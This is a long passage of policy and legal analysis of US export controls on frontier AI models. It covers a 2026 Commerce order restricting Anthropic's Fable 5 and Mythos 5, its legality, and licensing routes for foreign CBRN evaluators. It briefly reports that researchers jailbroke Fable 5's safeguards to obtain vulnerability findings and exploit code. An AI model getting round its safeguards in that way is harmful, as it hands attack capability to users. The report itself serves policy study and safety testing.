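In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it, so developers never tested these provisions in practice. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026.

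In June 2026, the regulations still contained a control on model weights, although the government had disavowed it. Commerce could hardly have relied on that control against Anthropic, and it would have been poorly suited to the purpose anyway, because Anthropic's customers never receive the weights.

Since the rescission, no entry on the Commerce list specifically covers model weights. Sending a closed model's weights to a tester in London is still an export, but it would not ordinarily need a licence unless BIS had ordered otherwise or the developer knew of a forbidden use. Developers still have strong commercial reasons not to send the weights abroad.

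### Is-informed letters

BIS can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new regulation. BIS had used such letters mainly to block sales of advanced chips to China. HSF Kramer mentions letters sent to the chipmaker Nvidia as recently as 2025.

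BIS can also impose a licence requirement through an is-informed letter with less review by other departments than it needs to grant a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the same process. According to S&P Global (2026), the letter to Anthropic did not.

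Gregory Meeks, the committee's ranking Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Secrecy is also a practical problem, because a second developer with a similar model can't read the first developer's letter to learn what worried the government. The letter also doesn't bind the second developer.

The letter to Anthropic concerned cybersecurity, but Commerce can use the same tool for CBRN risks. Just Security points out that Commerce can privately require a licence for any activity it finds may involve developing weapons of mass destruction.

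### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to defend computer systems.

Amazon researchers then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, later said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

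Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Its central requirement was that, until further notice, Anthropic apply for an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026).

Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026) lists the transfers that the order covered:

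- sending a model out of the United States
- sending it from one foreign country to another
- passing it on within a foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States

The last item covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including people on work visas in its American offices, but not permanent residents. Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's usual online system, but it had only 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

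He cited two legal authorities. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

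That risk was the official reason for the order. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, says officials feared that such users could deploy the models. But Lutnick did not explain how these users would obtain the models or what they would do with them. Sacks publicly gave a more concrete reason, saying the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

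Anthropic turned off both models for everyone, Americans included, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy.

Anthropic complied with the directive but disagreed with it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the jailbreak narrow and said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were generally enough to withdraw a model, nearly all new releases would stop, because no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

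Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, blocking Fable 5 did little to keep this capability from a foreign intelligence service. The tests don't show whether a better version of the jailbreak could have unlocked more of the underlying model's capabilities, which was presumably the government's real worry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter two days after the order.

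### The exemption and the withdrawal

Lutnick partly lifted the order on 26 June. His second letter removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the organisations numbered more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Lutnick referred to "certain trusted partners" and said appropriate safeguards were in place.

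The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Lutnick also kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, apparently without Commerce needing to issue an export order. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary process. President Trump had set up that process by executive order on 2 June, inviting developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release.

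Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of the remaining diversion risks as the basis. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

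The withdrawal was conditional. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw the third letter, reported that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. A foreign evaluator planning a long study of one of these models therefore can't be sure of keeping access until the end.

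### Was the order lawful?

No court ruled on this question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other law. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Legion's lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the wider questions about government authority remained.

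The main doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. According to Harvard Law Review, treating use as export would be a considerable stretch, since BIS has said that potential access to technology doesn't amount to a release. The government's best reply is probably that a user could obtain much of what the weights contain through "distillation", which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

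But the same argument would also apply to object code, the version of a program that computers run. Engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. Distillation also doesn't seem to justify stopping one foreign employee from asking the model a few questions.

The choice of section 744.22 is the weakest part of the order. That section concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, whereas Lutnick's requirement covered foreign persons of any nationality or occupation. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support for the fear of diversion, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person on that basis. The risk that online customers lie about where they are, which Commerce might cite, is a reason for better identity checks, but it does little to justify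 restricting staff whose passports Anthropic had already seen.

In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that section 4817 requires for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler later answered that no interagency review was necessary. He was speaking about is-informed letters in general, so his answer doesn't fully address one that also relied on section 4817.

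The Harvard Law Review suggests another defence, that Fable 5 was exempt because it had been widely disseminated. This seems weaker, because Anthropic had sold access to the model widely but had never published it.

Rozenshtein, more sympathetic to the government than most commentators, found the authority plausible. He suggested that Commerce might be targeting dangerous answers, which can count as technology, and blocking the whole model because it didn't trust the filters. That theory avoids the remote-access problem, since an answer does reach the user. But he wrote before the letter became public, and the letter's requirement applied to the models, not to particular kinds of answer.

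The order is most defensible where it covered foreign employees who handle the model weights. But as Rozenshtein noted, a company may need some of these employees to fix the problem.

### What the order did to testing

Between 12 and 26 June, Anthropic needed a licence to let a foreign employee use either model, even to repair the safeguards. The second letter then allowed its foreign staff to use Mythos 5 without one. Until 30 June, Anthropic still formally needed a licence to let them use Fable 5, although it was the safer version and the one whose safeguards needed repair. Anthropic has not said how it divided the work.

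The order had no separate exemption for outside evaluators. The British AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, along with the US government and several private groups. As part of a foreign government, it counted as a foreign person under the order, and a list of American institutions would not have included it. According to CNAS (2026), the institute had developed a powerful new method of jailbreaking closed models in February 2026. The order therefore shut out one of the organisations most likely to find the next weakness, unless Commerce gave it a licence. There seems to be no public record of such a licence.

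The two governments continued to cooperate. On 23 July the British institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the two bodies compared it with American models whose system-level safeguards had been switched off.

The order didn't forbid US staff at an American evaluator such as METR to use the models, but Anthropic had turned them off for all users. Separating US persons from foreign persons would be much easier among a few dozen testers than among hundreds of millions of customers. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. In a future case, it might block only foreign testers and let American ones keep working.

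The order also applied to every use of the two models, although a dispute about software vulnerabilities had prompted it. A Canadian biologist would have needed a licence to test Fable 5 on questions about pathogens. No ordinary CBRN rule is that broad, and under the Commerce list the same biologist could have read most of the answers without a licence.

CAISI could keep testing because it belongs to the US government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis of the risks, Kessler pointed to CAISI, so CAISI's work probably influenced the decisions.

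It is hard to say how much. Lutnick credited BIS's evaluation of diversion risk, and the description of CAISI's findings comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in a good result. If CAISI did find the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, the original order is harder to understand. CAISI's full results might explain this, but the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that administration officials told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. Foreign specialists could not repeat the test during the ban or read CAISI's evaluation afterwards.

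### Remote-access bills in Congress

Congress had not extended export controls to remote use by early December 2026, although the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would authorise BIS to regulate and license remote access to controlled items and to penalise violations.

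The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* refers to access to "an item", not only to chips, and includes negligent access, although the bill's supporters were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent American chips through the cloud. If BIS treated a model as an item, it could use this power to require a licence for a foreign evaluator's login. BIS would have to decide to do so, since the bill would not automatically require a licence for every remote user.

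Senators Dave McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons introduced a narrower version, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), in December 2025, and the Senate sent it to its banking committee. Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* summarises it as covering people and organisations connected with countries such as China who use cloud infrastructure from outside the United States. A British tester who logs in to a finished model would fall outside it, having no such connection and using a model rather than cloud infrastructure. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends a broader definition of cloud infrastructure, though it focuses on access to computing power.

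Critics of the June order treated these bills as evidence that BIS lacked the power it had claimed, reasoning that the House would not vote to give BIS an authority it already had. The argument is good but not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes pass laws to clear up a doubt. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) says only that the 2018 Act does not "explicitly" address remote access.

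In early December 2026, Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass export-control provisions in the annual defence bill, including some from McCormick, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

BIS has meanwhile restricted remote computing by controlling the hardware. The November 2026 rule that rescinded entry 4E091 also requires a licence to export advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) describes this as a restriction on China's remote access to advanced computing. But the control depends on the transfer of a chip, so it does not apply to a toxicologist in London who logs in to a model in California.

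## Case-by-case licences

A developer must apply for a licence to show controlled test material to a foreign specialist, unless an exclusion or exception applies. Officials then consider who the specialist is, what the developer wants to share and why. They approve most applications. But in 2025 BIS took two months on average to process one, and developers usually allow only weeks for testing before a release.

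### An application to BIS

The company applies through BIS's online system. For technology, the form requires only a general description, such as "manuals", and the details go in a letter of explanation. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, an online copy of the rule, lists what the letter must cover. The letter must identify everyone involved and the exact place where they will use the technology. It must also describe the technology's type, form and purpose, any comparable technology available abroad, and the "technical scope", meaning the limits of the data the company will share.

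A manufacturer applying for a licence can take the technical scope from its drawings, but an evaluator has no equivalent, because the model hasn't written its answers yet. The evaluator would probably have to describe a category, such as non-public information about producing listed pathogens that a named model generates in a named series of tests. If the category is narrow, the model may write something outside it, but a broad one leaves officials unsure what they are approving.

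A deemed-export application also concerns a specific person, so the company normally includes the specialist's CV, immigration status and job description. A British toxicologist with a long publication record and a clear role in repairing safeguards should do well on the "material contribution" test for chemical and biological technology.

BIS has nine days to conduct an initial review of a licence application, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. It can then refer the application to the Defense, Energy and State departments, which have 30 days to respond. Each department recommends approving, denying or returning the application, as GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) explains. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and then, if necessary, to more senior officials. BIS is supposed to settle every application or refer it to the president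 within 90 days, not counting time the applicant spends answering questions.

A company can also apply for a licence for its American testers if it thinks their work might count as "support" for weapons. It must select "reexport" on the form, even if the testers never leave the office or share anything, and attach a complete explanation of the activity.

### Licences and agreements at DDTC

A company must normally register with DDTC before DDTC will consider its application, and an AI developer may never have registered. DDTC decides each application itself, often after consulting the Defense Department and other State Department offices.

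For a foreign employee in the United States, a company usually applies for a DSP-5, DDTC's standard licence for unclassified exports. The company describes the job and the technical data the employee will receive, and supplies the employee's CV and passport details. Because the ITAR count past citizenships, the employee's personal history matters more in a DSP-5 application than in an application to BIS.

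Ongoing work with a specialist abroad usually requires a technical assistance agreement, a contract between the American company and the foreign party that DDTC must approve before the work starts. It sets out who will receive which data and services, and bars recipients from passing the data to anyone else without authorisation. An agreement suits a long evaluation better than a licence for a single batch of documents, because it can cover advice and discussion as well as files.

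### Conditions and multi-year approvals

Both agencies attach conditions to their licences. The foreign specialist can normally receive only the information described in the application, and can't share it further. The company often has to follow a technology control plan, of the kind Just Security recommends for AI developers. For a CBRN evaluation, the plan might require the company to keep controlled transcripts in a separate folder, restrict access to named people, and log every prompt they enter and every file they open. If the agency makes the plan a condition of the licence, a company that fails to keep these logs may be breaking the law.

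Other departments may agree to an application only because of the conditions attached to it. Their officials told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed such conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or didn't fit its standard licensing provisions.

Both agencies can approve repeated transfers to the same named people for several years. BIS licences usually last four years, and a DSP-5 can last as long unless the employee's permission to stay in the country expires first.

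Licensing need not always clash with release schedules. A company that expects to employ a British toxicologist for three years can apply when it hires her, wait once, and then use the same licence for each new model, provided the licence's technical scope is broad enough to cover it. Licensing and release schedules still clash when a company hires a specialist for a single study, or needs a test that nobody had thought of when it applied.

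### How long applications take

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, in an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. That total covers every kind of licence, and the report gives no separate figure for deemed exports and no approval rate. The last overall approval rate is in the *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. BIS approved 85% of 37,943 applications that year, returned 13% without a decision and denied 2%, in an average of 38 days. BIS has also compiled deemed-export statistics for 2018 to 2022, which was before the slowdown.

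DDTC also denies few applications. It approved about 82% of nearly 3,000 applications for South Korea over three years and denied three, according to a State Department official cited in Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025). It returned almost all the others because they were incomplete or it needed more information. For an AI developer whose application has a vague technical scope, a return is probably a bigger risk than a denial.

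High approval rates partly reflect who applies. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* points out that companies seldom spend time and money on an application they expect to be denied. The figures don't include, for example, a developer that never applied for a licence for its Chinese engineer.

Exporters report much longer waits than BIS does. CSIS, a Washington research centre, surveyed 31 exporters between January and March 2026 and published the results in April. Among respondents, 56% reported an average review time above 180 days, and a third reported 300 days or more. Some complained of particularly long delays for deemed exports.

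The table compares these figures. The chip figure comes from industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* and covers exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom.

| Applications | Time |
|---|---|
| All BIS applications, fiscal year 2023 | 38 days on average |
| All BIS applications, 2024 | 60 days on average |
| All BIS applications, 2025 | 62 days on average |
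| Chips for allies, first half of 2025 | 76 days on average |
| CSIS survey, 7 firms without China as a main market | 135 days (median) |
| CSIS survey, 20 firms with China as a main market | 210 days (median) |

The official and survey figures can both be right. BIS's average covers only the applications it processed during the year, so an application pending since the previous spring doesn't count until BIS decides it. The survey has its own bias, because CSIS sent it through three trade associations, about two-thirds of respondents were semiconductor firms, and unhappy companies were probably more likely to answer. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for biology.

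In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren compared the 62-day average with 38 days in 2023 and blamed BIS's current leaders. But the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, before they took office, so they are more clearly responsible for failing to bring it down than for the increase. BIS lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, according to Bloomberg figures in Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*. The same article reports that Kessler, who heads BIS, insists on personally examining nearly every application. Warren asked him whether he was reviewing applications himself.

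Kessler (2026) defended the closer attention in *FY27 BIS Budget*, his written testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. He complained that BIS had been "rubber-stamping" licences before the Trump administration, but gave no processing times. According to IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, he said at the hearing that BIS was applying more scrutiny to licences. He asked Congress for 370 more enforcement posts and 38 in the unit that handles licensing. But those 38 people would mainly provide technical assessments for enforcement cases, so they might not shorten the queue much.

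Two members of that committee, Gregory Meeks and Darrell Issa, had already introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026). It would direct BIS to decide licence applications within 90 days, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. A 90-day deadline would help a chip exporter who has waited a year but would do little for a developer with six weeks to test a model.

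BIS accepts requests to prioritise licence applications that are urgently needed for national security or the safety of life and property, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Processing Focusing on National Security, Safety*. The applicant adds a short justification to the form and emails BIS. An evaluator or developer could argue that a test for biological weapons risk qualifies, but BIS's example is support for military operations, and there seems to be no public case of an AI evaluation getting priority.

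### Four testers and one model

Suppose an American developer has six weeks to test a model before release, and four specialists will read the transcripts. Three work in its San Francisco office: a British employee and an Indian employee, both on work visas, and a US permanent resident who was born in China. The fourth is a Canadian contractor who works alone in Toronto. The British, Indian and Canadian specialists have never held another citizenship or permanent residency.

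The transcripts contain non-public information that meets the legal definitions. Most of it is about producing listed pathogens. Some is about the toxins in the two Commerce entries that require a licence for every country, and some is ITAR technical data about agents modified for use as weapons.

| Tester | Pathogen production (EAR) | The two toxin entries (EAR) | Modified agents (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
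| British employee | No licence | Licence | Authorisation |
| Indian employee | No licence | Licence | Authorisation |
| Permanent resident born in China | No licence | No licence | No authorisation |
| Canadian contractor in Toronto | No licence | Licence | Authorisation |

The permanent resident counts as a US person, regardless of birthplace, and can start on everything immediately.

The Indian employee can see most of the pathogen material without a licence, as British and Canadian citizens can, because India joined the Australia Group in 2018. The company should still check the country table in the EAR, which decides the matter. A South African or Brazilian employee might need a licence for the pathogen material, and getting it could become the slowest part of the project.

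The contractor receives an ordinary export rather than a deemed one, but the answers are the same as for the British employee because the ITAR exemption for Canada doesn't cover biological agents. The company would probably apply for a DSP-5 for each of the two employees, but a technical assistance agreement for the contractor.

There is no wait for the pathogen material. If the company files all its other applications on the first day of testing, they run in parallel, and the total wait is the time the slowest one takes. At BIS's 2025 average of 62 days, the toxin licences would arrive almost three weeks after the test ended. At the 135-day median for firms whose main markets don't include China, they would arrive closer to three months after it ended.

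Bloomfield and colleagues put DDTC's response time at a "month or more". Even if DDTC answered in exactly 30 days, and the company had already registered and written its applications, the three foreign specialists would have only 12 days with the ITAR material.

The company could therefore run most of the biology test on time with the whole team, but it would have trouble with the toxins and with anything about weaponisation. Losing the weaponisation answers is probably more serious, because they show most directly whether the model could help an attacker.

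### Waiting, excluding people or testing less

Bloomfield and colleagues expect developers to respond to these delays by postponing a release, using only Americans or testing less. They don't name a company that has done so, and there seems to be no public record of a developer applying for a licence for a CBRN evaluation. A company would have good reasons to keep quiet, since admitting that it cut a test short could hurt it with customers, regulators and perhaps a court.

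Other industries provide some indirect evidence. In the CSIS survey, 85% of firms said they now allow for licensing delays when they plan sales, and 20% were restructuring their business to avoid certain controlled items.

In Zheng's July survey for the US-China Business Council, *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), about a third of the companies (seven of 20, judging by the percentages) complained of delayed deemed-export licences. Companies described unjustified rejections, trouble recruiting foreign nationals and fewer people for research projects. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) likewise reports that delays have made it difficult to bring foreign employees on board. Licensing therefore does affect who works on what, but the claim that it has affected a CBRN evaluation is still unsubstantiated.

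Waiting for a licence is the safest choice if the developer also delays the release, but the developer then loses sales, and a competitor may get ahead with a less carefully tested model. If the developer releases the model on schedule while foreign specialists wait for the licence, they can report their findings only after the public has access. A multi-year licence reduces the problem, but only for a company that planned ahead.

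Using only US persons for the controlled material is quicker, and it is lawful as long as the company doesn't narrow the group to citizens. A large developer in San Francisco or Boston can recruit from American universities and national laboratories, so it may lose little expertise in common fields. The loss could be severe for an unusual toxin that only a handful of people in the world have worked with, although foreign experts can still write the questions.

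Narrowing the test is the worst of the three. A company that drops questions about weaponisation because the answers might be ITAR data loses the part of the evaluation it most needed. Outsiders may never notice, because public reports don't usually list the questions that were left out. A test run only by Americans at least produces an answer, even if a foreign specialist might have found more.

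A sensible developer would combine the first two. It could let allied colleagues read the pathogen material straight away, give the ITAR material to US persons, and apply early for multi-year licences for the foreign specialists it relies on most. A small evaluation group may not have the lawyer or the foresight this requires.

### What the government gets from individual review

The main benefit of case-by-case licensing is that the government gets information about a particular person before that person sees any controlled technology. Scott (2023) wrote in *Management Alert*, for the Commerce Department's inspector general, that licensing gives BIS the information it needs to judge whether a foreign national is suitable. A company can check a CV and call references, but it can't search classified intelligence. BIS has a unit that gathers such intelligence about the foreign parties to an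 application. The unit contributed to 629 cases in the 2023 fiscal year, fewer than 2% of the total, so most applicants don't seem to get that kind of check.

Officials can also catch one another's mistakes. In the same year, departments sent 614 disputed applications to the interagency committee, and 45 of those went to a higher level. An audit by Commerce OIG (2024) found that licensing officers' work adequately reduced the risk of wrongly approving exports to China. The finding is only moderately positive, but it is some evidence that the reviews do more than delay exports.

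For an AI evaluation, though, officials can review the person receiving the information more effectively than the information itself. They can decide whether they trust a British toxicologist, but they would have to rely on the company to notice if the model wrote something far more dangerous than the application described.

Follow-up is weaker still. DDTC's Blue Lantern programme checks foreign parties before and after a shipment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. An inspector can visit a warehouse to see whether an engine part arrived, but cannot similarly check whether a specialist repeated something from a transcript.

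GAO recommended in 2002 that the Commerce Department monitor whether companies obey the security conditions in deemed-export licences. In 2011 it found that the department still had no programme to do this. A senior BIS official later told the inspector general's office that BIS had carried out the 2002 recommendations, but Scott did not verify this. If nobody checks access logs, requiring them mostly helps investigators after something has gone wrong.

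The government has itself given up individual review when it thought licensing would do too much harm. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced chip technology to China but exempted deemed exports, because it and the other departments feared that licensing them would damage American innovation. American companies could therefore share the technology with Chinese nationals on their staff without a licence under that rule. Scott warned that the exemption could let the technology reach China's military. BIS relied partly on companies' own procedures for tracking what their foreign staff could see, and did not check whether those procedures worked.

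## General authorisations already in US law

OpenAI's request was quite ordinary in form. US law already lets companies make many controlled transfers without applying for a licence, and the "exemptions, authorizations, or clarifications" Lehane asked for cover most of the existing ways of doing so. The subject makes the request difficult, because officials have left chemical and biological weapons information out of most of these arrangements. Where they have included it, a government is usually involved.

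### Who decides and who takes the risk

| Form | Effect | Who judges whether a transfer qualifies | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence required | The rules ask for no licence for that information and country | The company | The company |
| Licence exception (EAR) | Lifts a licence requirement that would otherwise apply | The company, though BIS reviews a notice first for a few exceptions | The company |
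| General licence (EAR) | Does the same through a BIS order for a particular situation | The company, sometimes with reports to BIS afterwards | The company |
| Exemption (ITAR) | Lifts the need for DDTC's approval | The company | The company |
| Clarifying guidance | Explains how an agency reads the existing rules | The company applies it to its own facts | The company, though having followed it helps its defence |

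For every authorisation in the table, the company bears the risk of misreading the conditions. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*, a company that uses one of the EAR's licence exceptions certifies that it has met all the conditions and must keep records. If it has misread a condition, it has exported without a licence. A case-by-case licence is safer in this respect because officials have already considered the named recipient, although the company can still break the law by sharing more than the licence allows.

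The government can withdraw some of these permissions more easily than others. BIS can revoke any licence exception without notice to protect national security or foreign policy. Where the rules require no licence, BIS normally has to amend them to impose one. *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) made the opposite change in December 2023, removing chemical and biological controls on specified pathogens and toxins going to Australia Group members. But an is-informed letter can impose a licence requirement immediately, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic did.

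Guidance would be the quickest to issue, since an agency can publish it without amending a regulation. But it gives the least protection, as Anthropic found when BIS's published opinions on cloud software did not prevent the June order. The timing is also poor, as *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

A few exceptions let exporters proceed without a licence if they first notify the government and it doesn't object. Exporters of certain advanced chips to countries such as China can use exception NAC if they notify BIS at least 25 days ahead and BIS doesn't tell them to get a licence. For food exports to Cuba, government departments have eleven business days to object. A 25-day notice filed on the first day of a six-week CBRN evaluation would leave foreign specialists only 17 days to work, but a licence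 would probably arrive after the test had ended.

### Exception GOV

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest GOV, the exception for governments, as a possible route for specialists from outside the Australia Group. They say it permits transfers to foreign agencies and international organisations that work with the United States or an ally on counterproliferation or biodefence. Neither "counterproliferation" nor "biodefence" appears in the December 2025 text of GOV, so they seem to be summarising several general clauses. Those clauses treat chemical information quite differently from biological information.

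One clause covers items for the official use of a "cooperating government", a term that includes the British government. It excludes some encryption and military items and anything controlled for nuclear proliferation reasons, but it doesn't exclude chemical or biological items. On this wording, a developer could probably send transcripts to the British AI Security Institute in London about the two toxin entries that otherwise need a licence for every country. The institute has to use them within a cooperating government's territory, so the clause might not cover a staff member who reads them in San Francisco. The clause doesn't cover private British contractors.

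Another clause comes closest to what Bloomfield and colleagues describe. It lets a private company export items to support a US government programme with a foreign government, if the company has a contract with the responsible agency and written authorisation from the agency's head or a delegate. The authorisation has to list the items, the recipients and any limits on releasing technology to foreigners. But the clause excludes items controlled for chemical or biological weapons reasons, which are most of what a joint biodefence project would need to share. BIS gives no reason in the text, but it probably wanted officials to examine such transfers individually.

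Two shorter clauses of GOV look more promising. One allows a company to transfer technology under a contract with a US agency "if the contract provides for such technology", excluding only technology for developing or producing certain military items. The other covers exports that the Defense or Energy Department requests or directs in writing. If CAISI hired a developer to run a CBRN evaluation, and the contract provided for a named South African toxicologist to read the results, GOV might allow the developer to share the pathogen and toxin technology with the toxicologist without a licence.

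A careful lawyer would hesitate to rely on this. BIS excluded chemical and biological items from the clause on joint programmes, and might object if a company used a neighbouring clause to get the same result. A voluntary testing agreement with CAISI may also not count as a contract. BIS seems never to have said publicly whether these clauses cover AI evaluations. Confirming that they do would be a much smaller step than creating a new exception, but it would help only developers whose tests the government had commissioned.

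CAISI could also share material itself, because GOV covers exports that a US agency makes for its own official use. But an agency can't act as a "transmittal agent" for a private company, so a developer couldn't route its transcripts through CAISI merely to avoid a licence. Contractors who support the agency must work in a government facility or under a government employee's direct supervision.

GOV already contains one general authorisation for sharing chemical weapons knowledge with foreigners. It lets companies release controlled technology to international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, including by talking to them in the United States. It also allows controlled technology for training the inspectorate. Inspectors, like evaluators, have a protective purpose, and nobody needs to apply for a licence before answering their questions. But inspectors work for a treaty organisation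 with its own confidentiality rules, and the United States has a treaty duty to admit them, whereas an AI company chooses its own testers.

No exception in Part 740 can authorise the release of data that the State Department controls. Section 125.4 of the ITAR contains a somewhat similar exemption for technical data that the Defense Department asks a company in writing to disclose. A developer would need such a request, and would be wise to ask DDTC whether it agreed that the exemption applied.

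### Exceptions STA and TSR

Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) replaces licences for transfers to close allies. It covers nationals of a first group of countries even when the technology is controlled because of chemical or biological weapons. A company that releases technology to one of these nationals in the United States only has to give written notice that US law limits further disclosure, which it can do with a clause in a non-disclosure agreement.

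STA's limitations then exclude nearly everything that a biology evaluation would need:

- anything controlled under the Chemical Weapons Convention
- the listed viruses, bacteria and fungi, and technology for making them
- the two toxin entries that need a licence for every country, and technology for making those toxins
- genetic elements and plant pathogens, and technology for making them
- disposal technology for listed chemicals, pathogens and toxins

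A few toxins remain eligible. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) added a paragraph to the pathogen and toxin entry to clarify which items qualified.

These exclusions have less effect than they appear to, because the countries in STA's first group also belong to the Australia Group, and their nationals already need no licence for most of this technology. STA would be useful for the two toxin entries, but it excludes them. A second group includes South Africa, whose nationals do need a licence for pathogen technology, but STA covers that group only for items controlled solely for national security reasons. STA therefore removes few licence requirements for CBRN testing.

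TSR, the exception for restricted technology and software, applies only where national security is the sole reason for the licence requirement, so it can't cover technology controlled for chemical or biological reasons. The recipient must first promise in writing not to pass the technology to nationals of certain countries.

BIS doesn't explain either limit in the regulations, but the history of the controls suggests a reason. The national security controls are mainly meant to keep military technology from rival states, and an ally's promise is good protection against that. Chemical and biological controls also have to guard against small groups of any nationality, and a list of friendly countries is less useful for that. A treaty also underlies the chemical weapons controls, and BIS can't set it aside by creating an exception.

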